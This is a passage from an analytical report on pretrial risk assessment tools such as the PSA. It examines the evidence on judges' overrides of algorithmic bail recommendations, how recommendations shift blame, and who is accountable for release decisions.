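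A third possibility is that the judge already knew most of what was on the printout. Court commissioner Jason Hanson, who presided over the vast majority of the hearings, told the researchers that the PSA used mostly the same facts he considered important. Prosecutors usually summarized the defendant's record, and Hanson could look it up himself. He did learn some things from the printout, such as pending cases the prosecutor had missed. He paid more attention to the scores and past missed court dates than to the recommendation, because he doubted that the recommendation was based on evidence.

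Hanson nevertheless believed the PSA had improved his decisions, and called it "the best tool I have". When the researchers asked in December 2019 how he would react if it turned out to have no effect on arrests, missed court dates or jail time, he said he would be "astonished". His confidence is a reason to be careful with surveys in which judges praise an instrument.

### One judge and two imperfect groups

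Hanson heard most of the cases, so the trial mainly measured how one experienced judge responded to the PSA. A newer judge, or one without lawyers in the room, might have learned more from it. Thousands of cases make the estimate for Hanson more precise but add little information about other judges.

Hanson also said that he got better at guessing what the PSA would show when he didn't have it. Researchers call this spillover. It makes the group without the PSA more like the group with it, so the trial may have underestimated the effect of introducing the PSA. Greiner and colleagues note that staff had searched more records than Hanson could, so he could not be sure of his guesses. Using only each person's first case removes hearings where a judge might remember a defendant's earlier printout, but it doesn't remove the effect of what the judge has learned about the formula. The Utah judges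 also saw some files with the PSA and some without, so they could have learned in the same way.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) examines the related problem that judges may respond differently depending on how researchers distribute the scored cases among them. Its simulations use the Dane County data but divide the cases among several imaginary judges to see how the estimated effect would change. A trial with many real judges could prevent most spillover by having some of them work without the PSA throughout.

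The estimates of unnecessary bail assume that the PSA could affect defendants only by changing the bail decision, but in Dane County it could affect them in other ways. Hanson usually mentioned the PSA when he announced his decision in front of the defendant. When he referred people to supervision, staff normally used the level the PSA recommended, while in cases without the PSA they chose the level themselves. This does not affect the finding that outcomes were the same in both groups, because that comparison includes all the effects of the printout. But if supervision changed how people behaved on a signature bond, the number who would have stayed out of trouble on one would differ between the groups, and the estimates of unnecessary bail could be wrong. The Utah trial avoided part of this problem because defendants there attended no hearing where a judge could mention the score.

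## Whether judges' overrides improve decisions

A judge may reject a recommendation because they want to release more or fewer people than the officials who set the threshold. They may also disagree with the tool about who is risky, for instance believing that a defendant with a low score is more dangerous than one with a high score. How many people to release depends on how bad jail is compared with a new arrest, and outcome data can't prove a judge wrong about that, but they can show how well the judge ranks defendants by risk. If the people a judge picks for release are arrested less often than the same number picked by score, the judge's overrides have improved the decisions.

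The number of overrides doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Suppose three judges each see 100 similar defendants, and the matrix recommends releasing the 80 with the lowest scores. Each judge releases only 60, so each makes 20 overrides. Judge A releases the 60 with the lowest scores. Judges B and C each jail ten of those 60 and release ten of the next 20 instead.

| Judge | Released people who got into trouble | Misconduct rate | Rate if the 60 lowest scorers had gone home | Difference |
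|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 60 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| B | 9 of 60 | 15% | 10% | 5 points worse |
| C | 3 of 60 | 5% | 10% | 5 points better |

Judge A merely wants a stricter threshold. B ranks people worse than the instrument does, and C ranks them better. Angelova and colleagues measure this difference for each judge with the formula

ΔM = M(judge) − M(instrument at the judge's release rate).

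The measure takes the share of the judge's released defendants who miss court or are arrested again, and subtracts the share who would have done so if the court had released the same number of people in order of score, lowest risk first. If the result is positive, the judge released more people who missed court or were rearrested than the instrument would have. Because both release the same number of people, the judge also jailed that many more people who would have come to court and avoided arrest. The judge therefore did worse than the instrument however officials weigh the two mistakes.

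### Estimating what the instrument would have done

Angelova and colleagues applied the formula to 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in the mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's instrument recommended jail only for people with the highest new-arrest score, who made up about 16 percent of cases. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), 54 percent of those people were released anyway, and 12 percent of the people recommended for release were not.

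Court records contain the first term of the formula but not the second, because nobody can observe what the ten low scorers Judge B jailed would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem.

The researchers addressed this problem by using the court's shift system. The court sits day and night, and judges rotate through it, so a defendant's judge depends largely on the time of the arrest. Judges on comparable shifts should see much the same mix of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so the outcomes of their cases approximate what would happen if the court released that whole group.

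For a given score cutoff, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate for people below it against the misconduct rate among those released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8 percent if everyone the instrument recommended releasing were released, and 14.7 percent if all defendants were. They repeated this for other cutoffs to estimate the misconduct rate under the instrument at each judge's release rate.

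### Most judges did worse

Earlier research had led people to expect the instrument to make better decisions than judges. Angelova and colleagues point to an influential study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), which used machine learning to simulate bail decisions. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 percent with no increase in jailing, or jailing fell by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. But the study didn't show what happens when a judge sees an algorithm's advice and can reject it. Dyevre's *Man and Machine* (2026) treats that as a separate question and concludes from the available evidence that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

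In the mid-Atlantic city, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than it would have been if the court had used risk scores to release the same share of people. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the instrument, and 10 percent did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 and 10 percent estimates in the 2025 Review of Economic Studies version, but the more detailed figures here come from their 2023 working paper.

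An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of people at random. This estimate is much less certain than the 90 percent figure. Its margin of error is about 28 points either way, and it varies greatly with the method and outcome used.

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the instrument | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
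| No adjustment for shifts | 97% | 41% |
| Curve instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |

In every version, most judges did worse than the instrument. The comparison with a lottery is weakest for missed court dates, where most judges did better than chance.

The people whom judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9 percent, higher than the 14.7 percent estimated for all defendants. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the city could have lowered the misconduct rate among released people by releasing everyone, which would have freed about 1,950 more people a year. But the total amount of misconduct would probably have risen. Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those 83 committed misconduct. If judges had released all 100, about 15 would have.

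### What the better judges did differently

The results for individual judges were too imprecise to rank them reliably, so the researchers divided the judges into a group that probably did worse than the instrument and a group with a better chance of beating it. The two groups overrode recommendations about equally often and treated the facts in the formula similarly. For example, both were considerably less likely to release someone on probation or parole than someone else with the same score.

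The difference seems to lie in information that the judges have and the instrument lacks. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the instrument's inputs. Both groups' predicted decisions were slightly worse than the instrument's. The better judges' actual decisions were better than their predicted ones. The weaker judges' actual decisions were worse than their predicted ones, so whatever else they were considering made their choices worse.

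Better and weaker judges used the information in the pretrial report differently. With the risk score and other recorded facts held equal, an out-of-state address lowered the chance of release by 9 percentage points before the weaker judges and 3 before the better ones, although it was a weak predictor of misconduct. The weaker judges also gave less weight to a violent charge involving an adult victim, which did predict misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones reported putting more weight on mental health, drug problems and finances, and less on race.

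The weaker judges also released fewer defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, their release rate fell by an average of 5.6 points, and NBER's graph shows a maximum drop of about 12 points. The better judges' rate hardly changed, although the difference between the groups falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. The extra caution achieved little, because misconduct among the people released did not noticeably decline.

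The better judges were about 10 percentage points less likely to set money bail. They were more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment (by 9 points), no contact with a victim (7 points) and pretrial supervision (13 points). These differences complicate the claim that these judges were better at prediction. If treatment works, some of the defendants they released stayed out of trouble because of it, and the formula would count those outcomes as good predictions by the judge.

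Money bail also complicates the findings, because the study counted people as released only if they actually got out. Of the people who got out despite a recommendation of jail, 82 percent had money bail. In most of these "overrides", then, the judge set bail and release depended on whether the defendant could raise the money. The weaker judges did particularly badly when they set money bail, so part of their poor record may come from letting defendants' finances determine who was released. A court could correct that without restricting overrides.

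Judges' results did not clearly differ by experience, sex, political party or whether they had a law degree. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that estimate was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the other characteristics.

### When judges follow release recommendations more often

In RAND's study, some judges followed fewer than 40 percent of release recommendations and others more than 70 percent. Judges with high rates released more than three times as many defendants as those with low rates. Yet recidivism did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups, and racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the recommendations more. RAND concludes that the stricter judges could release more people without harming public safety if they followed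 the recommendations more often.

A judge who accepts most recommendations to release people may be lenient, regardless of what the judge thinks of the instrument. RAND's comparison is therefore mostly about how many people to release, while Angelova and colleagues tested how well judges choose whom to release. The two studies still agree on one point: in the mid-Atlantic city, judges who released more people did not have higher misconduct rates among those they released. Their rates should have been higher if stricter judges were mainly jailing the riskiest people.

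RAND also found that judges who depart from the advice often penalize criminal history and the grade of the charge more than the instrument does. Goh and colleagues found much the same in New York. Judges' ages, previous occupations and the areas they represent helped predict how often they followed the advice, but half of the variation remained unexplained. Some of the inconsistency that reformers hoped to remove remains where a defendant's freedom depends that much on the judge.

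### Why Wisconsin points the other way

In Dane County, following the PSA-based table in every case would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did. This study and the mid-Atlantic one addressed different questions in very different courts, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Local point system | PSA and the county's table |
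| Judges | 62 | Mostly one court commissioner |
| Information before the decision | Mainly a printed report | Police account and both lawyers |
| Decision studied | Person got out or stayed in jail | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Instrument's threshold | Moved to match each judge's release rate | Fixed by the county |
| Outcome | Missed court or new arrest, combined | Missed court, new arrest and new violent arrest, separately |
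| Main measure | Misconduct rate among released people | Unnecessary bail and signature bonds followed by misconduct |

The threshold probably matters most. For example, Judge A ranks people exactly as the instrument does, but suppose that only five of the 20 people A jailed against the recommendation would have got into trouble. A would then have prevented five cases of misconduct but jailed 15 people needlessly, making ten more mistakes than the matrix. A would be less accurate than the matrix under the Dane County method, while Angelova and colleagues' formula would give a difference of zero.

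In Dane County, the table's recommendations were stricter than the judge's decisions, so at least some of the extra unnecessary bail it recommended probably came from its threshold for recommending bail rather than from poor ranking of defendants by risk.

But a stricter table should also have led to fewer signature bonds followed by a new arrest, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear reduction. Their bounds may be too wide to detect one. It is also possible that the PSA ranked people poorly in their study, whereas the mid-Atlantic instrument predicted misconduct almost as well as machine learning.

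The Dane County commissioner also had a better chance of learning something useful that the formula left out, because he decided after hearing both lawyers. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally made up their minds from the printed report before hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. The prosecutor almost never attended, and the hearings usually took less than five minutes.

Even if the courts had been identical, one commissioner's results could easily differ from the average of 62 judges. About one in ten mid-Atlantic judges beat the instrument, and the Dane County commissioner may be like them.

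A fairer comparison would raise the Dane County table's threshold until the table recommended cash bail as often as the judge set it. The trial's data would allow this test, because Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can evaluate rules that the county never used. Until someone runs it, the trial is good evidence against following that particular table in every case, but weak evidence that judges rank defendants better than formulas do.

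### Aims that the measure leaves out

The main objection to Angelova and colleagues' conclusion is that a judge may have lawful aims besides reducing the overall rate of misconduct. A judge who cares most about violence might accept more missed court dates in exchange for fewer assaults. Another might release a riskier defendant because jail would leave a child without a carer. Both judges could score badly on the formula while doing what they intended.

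Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city leaves judges little room for other aims, because they may consider a defendant's circumstances only as far as they bear on the risk of misconduct. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the instrument. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education or charge severity, at least 74 percent of judges did worse in every group.

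The weaker judges did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness either. Judges who did better than the instrument on misconduct also tended to have smaller gaps in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of all the judges had smaller gaps than the instrument would have produced.

Judges did even worse when only violent arrests counted, which is strong evidence against the suggestion that they were concentrating on violence. The evidence is less convincing about the defendant with a child, because carers are spread across all the groups, so the checks by group can't detect a judge who makes exceptions for them. In this city the law wouldn't allow such an exception unless it bore on risk, so the judge would still have failed at the legal task. The 90 percent figure would be harder to apply in a state that lets judges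 weigh the harm of detention itself.

Some of the unmeasured aims are less admirable. The judges Esthappan interviewed also faced heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A judge who jails someone to avoid bad publicity may have predicted the risk accurately. Better forecasts wouldn't change that decision, but a limit on overrides might.

### Restricting or improving overrides

Following the instrument in every case would probably improve the average result in a place like the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the city could prevent about 300 acts of misconduct a year, saving society about $2.8 million, without changing how many people each judge releases. The city's existing threshold would have worked nearly as well, since the instrument recommended releasing 84 percent of people and the judges released 83 percent. In Dane County, following the instrument would have meant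 much more bail.

A ban on all overrides would also stop the better judges from using what they know, and it would jail people because of a score, without the individual hearing that the law requires before detention. A court could instead restrict only harsh overrides, for example by requiring a second judge to approve them. RAND's findings support this approach, and so does Kentucky's experience with automatic release, except that missed court dates rose there. Angelova and colleagues' main result doesn't show how much restricting harsh overrides would help, because it combines them with lenient ones, and judges in the city made thousands of each.

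A court that tried to compromise by restricting only the weaker judges would struggle to identify them. The average judge in the study released about 500 people. With misconduct at 16 percent, chance alone could move that judge's rate by about 3 points in either direction, which is more than the average gap between judges and the instrument. The differences between judges do persist to some extent. After allowing for noise, the researchers found a correlation of 0.64 between judges' estimated performance in the first and second halves of their cases. In the raw data, however, performance in the first half explained only 8 percent of the variation in the second, so a court that took away discretion on that basis would restrict some judges who had only been unlucky.

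Training avoids this problem because a court can offer it to everyone. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges to disregard race and to consider a defendant's finances before setting money bail, and adding the better judges' useful private information to the instrument. But they compared the two groups of judges without training anyone, so it is unknown whether a weaker judge can learn to use a mental health history as well as a better one does. In a 2019 Hamilton Project proposal, Dobbie and Yang considered the evidence strong enough to move the default away from detention and cash bail for low-risk defendants nationwide, but they recommended only pilot tests of decision aids and performance reports for judges.

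Feedback could also backfire. Judges already tend to hear when people they release commit crimes, and a report listing more such cases could make them stricter. The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city became stricter after a single shocking case, which gave them almost no information about the next defendant. A report that compares each judge's misconduct rate with the instrument's at the same release rate would be safer, because a judge couldn't improve the result just by jailing more people.

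## Who answers for the decision

In July 2017 a robber killed Edward French, a photographer and film scout, for his camera at Twin Peaks in San Francisco. Police said one of the two suspects was a 19-year-old man who had left jail five days earlier. According to KPBS (2017), he was on felony probation for breaking into cars when police arrested him for gun possession. Judge Sharon Reardon followed a recommendation based on the PSA and released him with regular check-ins. French's sister told NBC Bay Area that the judge was "as responsible for my brother's death as the people that murdered him".

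A needless detention rarely gets this kind of attention. Keith White spent 83 days in a Kentucky jail, and nobody can show whether he would have come to court if the judge had released him. As McKay points out, a mistake is visible only when the decision was lenient. Suppose a judge sees 100 people who each have a 10 percent chance of a new arrest. If the judge releases them all, the police will arrest about ten, and a newspaper can name each one. If the judge jails them all, about 90 will be detained needlessly, but nobody can identify which 90.

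This difference pushes judges toward caution, especially if they need votes. Judges in two of the four courts that Esthappan studied stand for re-election. In one of them, judges spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that could put them in the next day's paper. Another judge described releasing someone who then hurts a person as the "worst nightmare". Esthappan found no similar public process for holding judges to account when they restrict someone who poses little risk.

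### How a recommendation could reduce the blame

If judges fear blame, a recommendation to release someone could make them more lenient even if it tells them nothing new about that person. Albright sets out the reasoning in a simple model, in which the judge compares two costs to his or her own reputation:

- cost of no money bail = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct
- cost of money bail = chance that the person stays in jail × blame for jailing someone

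Suppose that blame for misconduct is 10, blame for jailing someone is 1, and half of the people with money bail stay in jail. The judge's expected blame for setting money bail is then 0.5, so the judge will set it whenever the chance of misconduct is above 5 percent. If a recommendation to release halves the blame for misconduct, the threshold rises to 10 percent. The recommendation would therefore spare a defendant with an 8 percent risk from money bail, even though the forecast is the same.

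The model oversimplifies by assuming that misconduct after money bail makes the strict decision look correct and so brings judges no blame. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Part of the complaint was that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

### Kentucky before and after June 2011

Kentucky's law of June 2011 allowed an unusual test of the idea, because it recommended against money bail only for people at low or moderate risk, and judges could already hear the risk level before the law took effect. If recommendations work only by giving judges better information, the law should not have changed their decisions. If they work by reducing blame, money bail should have become less common for people at low and moderate risk but not for those at high risk.

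Albright studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, when the scoring formula stayed the same. Under the same law, police had to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences because a change in which defendants came before judges could have been mistaken for a change in how judges made decisions.

Before the law took effect, 31 percent of defendants at low or moderate risk avoided money bail. That share then rose by about 15 percentage points, or about 50 percent, relative to the high-risk group. It rose at every risk score from 0 to 13, while decisions for high-risk defendants barely changed, so it is unlikely that Kentucky judges had simply become more lenient overall.

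But the law also required officers to report the risk level, which some had not been doing. Some of the increase could have come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time. To separate the two effects, Albright compared people just above and just below the cutoffs between risk levels.

| Line | What differs across it | Gap in avoiding money bail before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
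| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | The risk level and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | The risk level only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

The gap grew by 6.2 points at the line between moderate and high risk. People just above that line were also more likely to have a felony conviction, but this was true before and after the law, so it can't explain the growth.

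At the other line, the gap was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. So up to a fifth of the risk level's effect may have been new. Albright calculates that this effect was at most 8.1 percentage points at the upper line, so the new part was at most 1.6. The recommendation itself therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Since 16 percent of people with a risk score of 14 avoided money bail, this is an increase of 30 to 40 percent for people near the line.

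Albright also found that among people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk points, the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. Any judge could see that these people were low risk, so hearing the risk level should have given the judge almost no new information.

### Blame and other explanations

These results are strong evidence that a recommendation influences judges beyond the information it gives them, but weaker evidence that it does so by reducing blame, which Albright did not measure directly. The study supports the blame explanation with some anecdotes, including reports that judges in New York City told people in court that they were releasing defendants only because the law forced them to.

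Judges may also have changed their decisions out of respect for the law, since the Kentucky statute's "shall" is stronger than advice. Or they may have taken the legislature's threshold as guidance on how much risk to accept. Effort could matter too, since judges had to give a reason for rejecting the recommendation. In a version of the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright is more cautious about the cause, writing only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which could include effort as well as blame.

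Judges later returned to some of their old habits. Shared blame alone would not easily explain this, since the legislature could have taken as much of the blame in 2016 as in 2011. But Kentucky had changed its instrument by then, so the two years aren't directly comparable. A better test would be whether recommendations influence judges most in cases that newspapers are likely to cover, or shortly before an election.

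Albright cites Hausman's study of U.S. immigration detention, which found a similarly large effect in the other direction. After officials removed recommendations to release people, the release rate fell by half. But the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes.

### A shield in both directions

Kentucky's recommendations were all lenient. A recommendation to detain someone could instead discourage release, because a judge who released that person would have ignored a warning.

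| Recommendation | If the judge releases the person | If the judge jails the person |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The judge can share the blame for a new offence | A mistake is invisible |
| Detain | The judge faces more blame than with no recommendation | A mistake is invisible, and the recommendation supports the decision |

A judge takes little risk by jailing someone, whatever the tool recommends. The recommendation mainly changes the judge's risk in releasing someone, so officials who lower a matrix's threshold for detention also make it harder for judges to be lenient. This may help explain why New York judges accepted nearly all strict recommendations in violent felony cases but fewer than a third of the lenient ones.

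Esthappan interviewed 27 judges from July 2022 to July 2023, 44 percent of those who handled pretrial hearings in the four courts. The interviews show judges using scores in both ways. One judge admitted to citing a score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". When a victim wanted someone locked up, this judge would explain that the law and a favourable score called for release.

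Another judge dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old accused of possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched the same judge detain a man with a low score who was charged with felony battery involving a gun with an extended magazine. The judge interrupted the public defender, who was still arguing from the low score, to give the order.

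Most of the hearings Esthappan observed in one court began with the judge announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When the score conflicted with their view of the case, judges would say "despite" the score and give that view. A defendant who heard both statements would have had trouble telling how much the score mattered.

Esthappan concludes that judges mainly used scores to justify restrictions. The interviews are better evidence that judges used scores selectively than that they used them mainly to justify restrictions, since several judges described using scores to release people. Esthappan also notes that interviews can't show how this selective use affected outcomes. Albright's results suggest that a lenient recommendation can increase leniency overall, even if some judges cite scores only when it suits them.

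Following a tool's recommendation doesn't always protect a judge from blame. Reardon had followed it, but French's family still blamed her. In KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates*, former San Francisco police chief Tony Ribera said that somebody had to answer for the error, but he didn't say who.

Members of the public may also blame the tool. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments with 200 people each, using bail cases based on real defendants. A program or a person advised on bail in one experiment and decided it in the other. Participants blamed the programs about as much as the people and expected both to justify themselves. But they assigned people more responsibility for doing the task and protecting the defendant's rights. A program can't pay compensation or lose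 an election, so blaming it has no consequences unless someone answers for it.

### Who decides what

At least five groups contribute to a release decision.

| Who | What they decide | Whether it is public | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation or vendor | Which facts count, and for how much | The PSA's points are public, but some companies keep their formulas secret | Courts can refuse to use the tool |
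| Legislature | The legal standard, and sometimes the recommendation | Yes | Voters, and people with a constitutional claim |
| Matrix committee | The thresholds and conditions | Many matrices are public | The court that adopted the matrix |
| Pretrial officer | The answers that go into the formula, and the report | The judge and lawyers see the result | The defendant's lawyer, if there is one |
| Judge | Release, detention and conditions | Usually, though Kentucky judges often decide by phone | A higher court, and in many places voters |

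The people furthest from the courtroom are the hardest for a victim or defendant to hold accountable. June Rodgers sued the foundation behind the PSA over her son's death, claiming it had supplied a defective product. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in March 2020. It ruled that the PSA is not a "product" under the state's liability law because the foundation does not distribute it commercially and a formula is nothing like a physical object (*Rodgers v. Christie*, FindLaw). The court added that holding people strictly liable for spreading ideas would raise serious free speech concerns.

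The ruling was about one state's product law, and the first of these reasons might not protect a company that sells its tool. Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019) quotes a broader reason that the trial judge had also given, which was that the PSA "merely informs" the release decision. On that view, the judge who made the decision is responsible, but American judges are generally immune from damages claims over their rulings. Nobody therefore pays damages if a release goes wrong, and usually nobody pays them for a needless detention either.

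Legislators answer to voters, but their choices are difficult to challenge in court. In 2018, the same federal appeals court had rejected a constitutional challenge to New Jersey's system of release without money bail. Officials who write a matrix are less visible than legislators. A defendant's lawyer can argue that the recommendation doesn't suit the case, but a bail hearing is a poor place to argue that the county set the wrong cutoff.

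Errors by pretrial staff should be the easiest to correct, since someone can compare the score with the record. After French's death, the sheriff's office and the nonprofit that calculated San Francisco's scores said they were recalculating the suspect's score and checking what staff might have left out. They did so only because someone had died, and probably nobody would have checked if staff had scored him too high and the judge had kept him in jail.

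Routine checks are still rare in San Francisco. San Francisco Superior Court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026) complains that the sheriff's office had reviewed only 22 of the 8,134 assessments from 2025. The office rated them 98 percent accurate. The court replies that such a small sample has a margin of error of 20 to 21 points, but this overstates the problem, because the margin is that wide only when about half of the results are wrong. Still, even if all 22 had been perfect, as many as one in eight of the rest could plausibly have contained an error.

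### Reasons and appeals

Some states require judges to explain departures from a recommendation. If the recommendation is lenient, a judge who detains the defendant must justify a decision whose mistakes stay hidden. If it is strict, a judge who releases the defendant must do extra work and risk more blame, when judges already have reason to avoid releasing people. A better rule would require reasons for every detention and every bail the defendant can't afford, whatever the recommendation. Nobody can learn whether a jailed person would have behaved, so the judge's reasons are the only part of the decision that anyone can check.

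The reasons also have to be specific, because a higher court can't test a phrase such as "flight risk".

Appeals are a suitable remedy for needless detention because the jailed person has a strong reason to bring one, but they are slow. Gerald Kowalczyk and Hassan Travis had both entered pleas by the time the highest courts in California and New Jersey ruled for them. Their cases changed the rules for later defendants, but people held for a few days on a small bail will usually be out before any appeals court reviews their cases.

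A quick review may do more for defendants who can't pay their bail. In Kentucky, if a defendant has not paid within 24 hours, the pretrial officer tells the court, and the judge can change the bail. The defendant doesn't need a lawyer to start this review. But the same judge may conduct it, with the same fear of blame, so it is more likely to correct an amount set too high by accident than one set to keep someone in jail.

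### Open formulas and regular checks

Publishing the formula lets researchers test it and lawyers recalculate a score, but it does not necessarily help a judge during a hearing. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites research in which people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting and correcting its errors. In other experiments, explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. The eight judges who misread explanations of the PSA had similar difficulties. Publication is therefore most useful to people who have time to work through the details, and even they can't tell from the formula alone that a clerk entered the wrong conviction.

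A duty to validate the tool, by regularly checking that its predictions are accurate, addresses a different problem. Validation requires good data and agreement about what to count, and San Francisco lacked both in 2026. The sheriff's office reported that 94 percent of the nonprofit's clients in 2025 had no new charges or probation or parole violations in court. The Superior Court counted arrests instead and found that 69.5 percent had no new arrest.

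The nonprofit's chief executive, David Mauroff, told Mission Local (2026) that the two sides used different methods and that their results did not conflict. He argued that an arrest doesn't prove an offence and that his organization followed the standard method in its field. His argument is a fair defence of the figure as a measure of how clients behaved. But the PSA predicts arrests, so someone checking its predictions needs to count arrests too.

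In April, San Francisco Superior Court asked for client records so that it could check the figures itself, but it had not received them by June 9. Its own calculation was rough because it had to assume that every client stayed under supervision until the case ended. The court has since announced that the county's Adult Probation Department will run the PSA, and its presiding judge said this would improve "clarity and accountability". A public department is subject to audits and reporting rules, but the move will help only if someone uses them to check more than 22 assessments.

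Validation also doesn't test how a formula is used. A formula can predict arrests accurately while the matrix recommends too much detention, or while judges ignore the formula more often for one racial group than another.

### Publishing override rates

Green recommends that agencies track overrides, partly to look for racial disparities. Publishing the results would let voters see patterns that no single case reveals. If a county recommends release for similar Black and white defendants, and judges override that recommendation twice as often for the Black defendants, the county should have to explain why.

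Publishing rates for individual judges is riskier. The rates are hard to compare and could increase the pressure on judges to be cautious. An election opponent could easily build an advertisement from a judge's releases against the tool's advice, but the public won't recognize the people jailed against that advice as victims.

A county could reduce this problem by reporting both kinds of override, along with how many low-scoring people stayed in jail because they could not pay. It could also estimate needless detention for whole groups. Albright's study of automatic release in Kentucky made a similar estimate of how many people would otherwise have faced needless money bail, although nobody could identify each of them.

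### When human oversight becomes an excuse

Green is sceptical of a more basic safeguard, the rule that a human must make the final decision. Green reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

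The argument has two steps. First, people are bad at the oversight these policies assign them. They often accept a tool's wrong advice and reject its good advice, and training reduces the problem without removing it. Oversight may even be harder than making a prediction from scratch, because the overseer has to spot the mistakes of a tool that usually predicts better than people do. Second, officials who believe in human oversight may adopt a tool they would otherwise have considered too inaccurate or unfair, so the overseer's presence makes the tool look acceptable without correcting its faults.

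Green cites as an example the *Loomis* sentencing case, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of a risk score partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that may only accompany decisions the judge would have made anyway, because a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them.

The rule also shifts blame from institutions to the people who use their tools. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed the investigators, although his department had chosen a system that he admitted was usually wrong. With pretrial tools, the foundation Arnold Ventures can similarly assign responsibility to judges, who can in turn cite the tool. Green quotes the foundation's statement that "[j]udges are not required to follow the PSA", while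 judges in Esthappan's study opened hearings by saying that a validated tool guided them.

Green would require an agency to justify the tool before anyone uses it. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show by experiment that it improves people's decisions. Researchers would test it first on laypeople and then on the officials who will use it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on surveillance technology. For decisions that need much discretion, Green would keep humans in charge and add an algorithm only where research shows a benefit.

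The evidence from pretrial courts supports part of this argument. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the instrument, as Green would expect. But the judge in Dane County set less unnecessary bail than the table would have, so a human decision-maker can sometimes be a useful safeguard. The difference between the two places is a good reason to test each tool in the court that will use it. But such tests would take time, and while a court waits for them, its judges still make unaided forecasts, whose errors are just as hard to see.

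### Why keep a named judge

There are good reasons to keep one person responsible for each decision, and Green does not propose removing the human. A defendant can tell a judge that her missed court date was the day of her mother's funeral, and the judge can respond. A higher court can examine the judge's reasons and reverse the order. If responsibility were spread among a foundation, a committee and a pretrial office, the defendant might have to persuade all three that something had gone wrong, and none could order her release that afternoon.

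But holding the judge responsible for everything makes the fear of blame worse. Much of what can go wrong follows from other people's choices. If officials recommend release for a group with a 15 percent chance of a new arrest, about 15 of every 100 people released will be arrested, even if every judge does the job well. The officials could publish that figure when they adopt the matrix and defend it when people are arrested. Critics could then hold the judge responsible only for what he or she controlled, such as noticing an error in the record or having a good reason for rejecting the recommendation.
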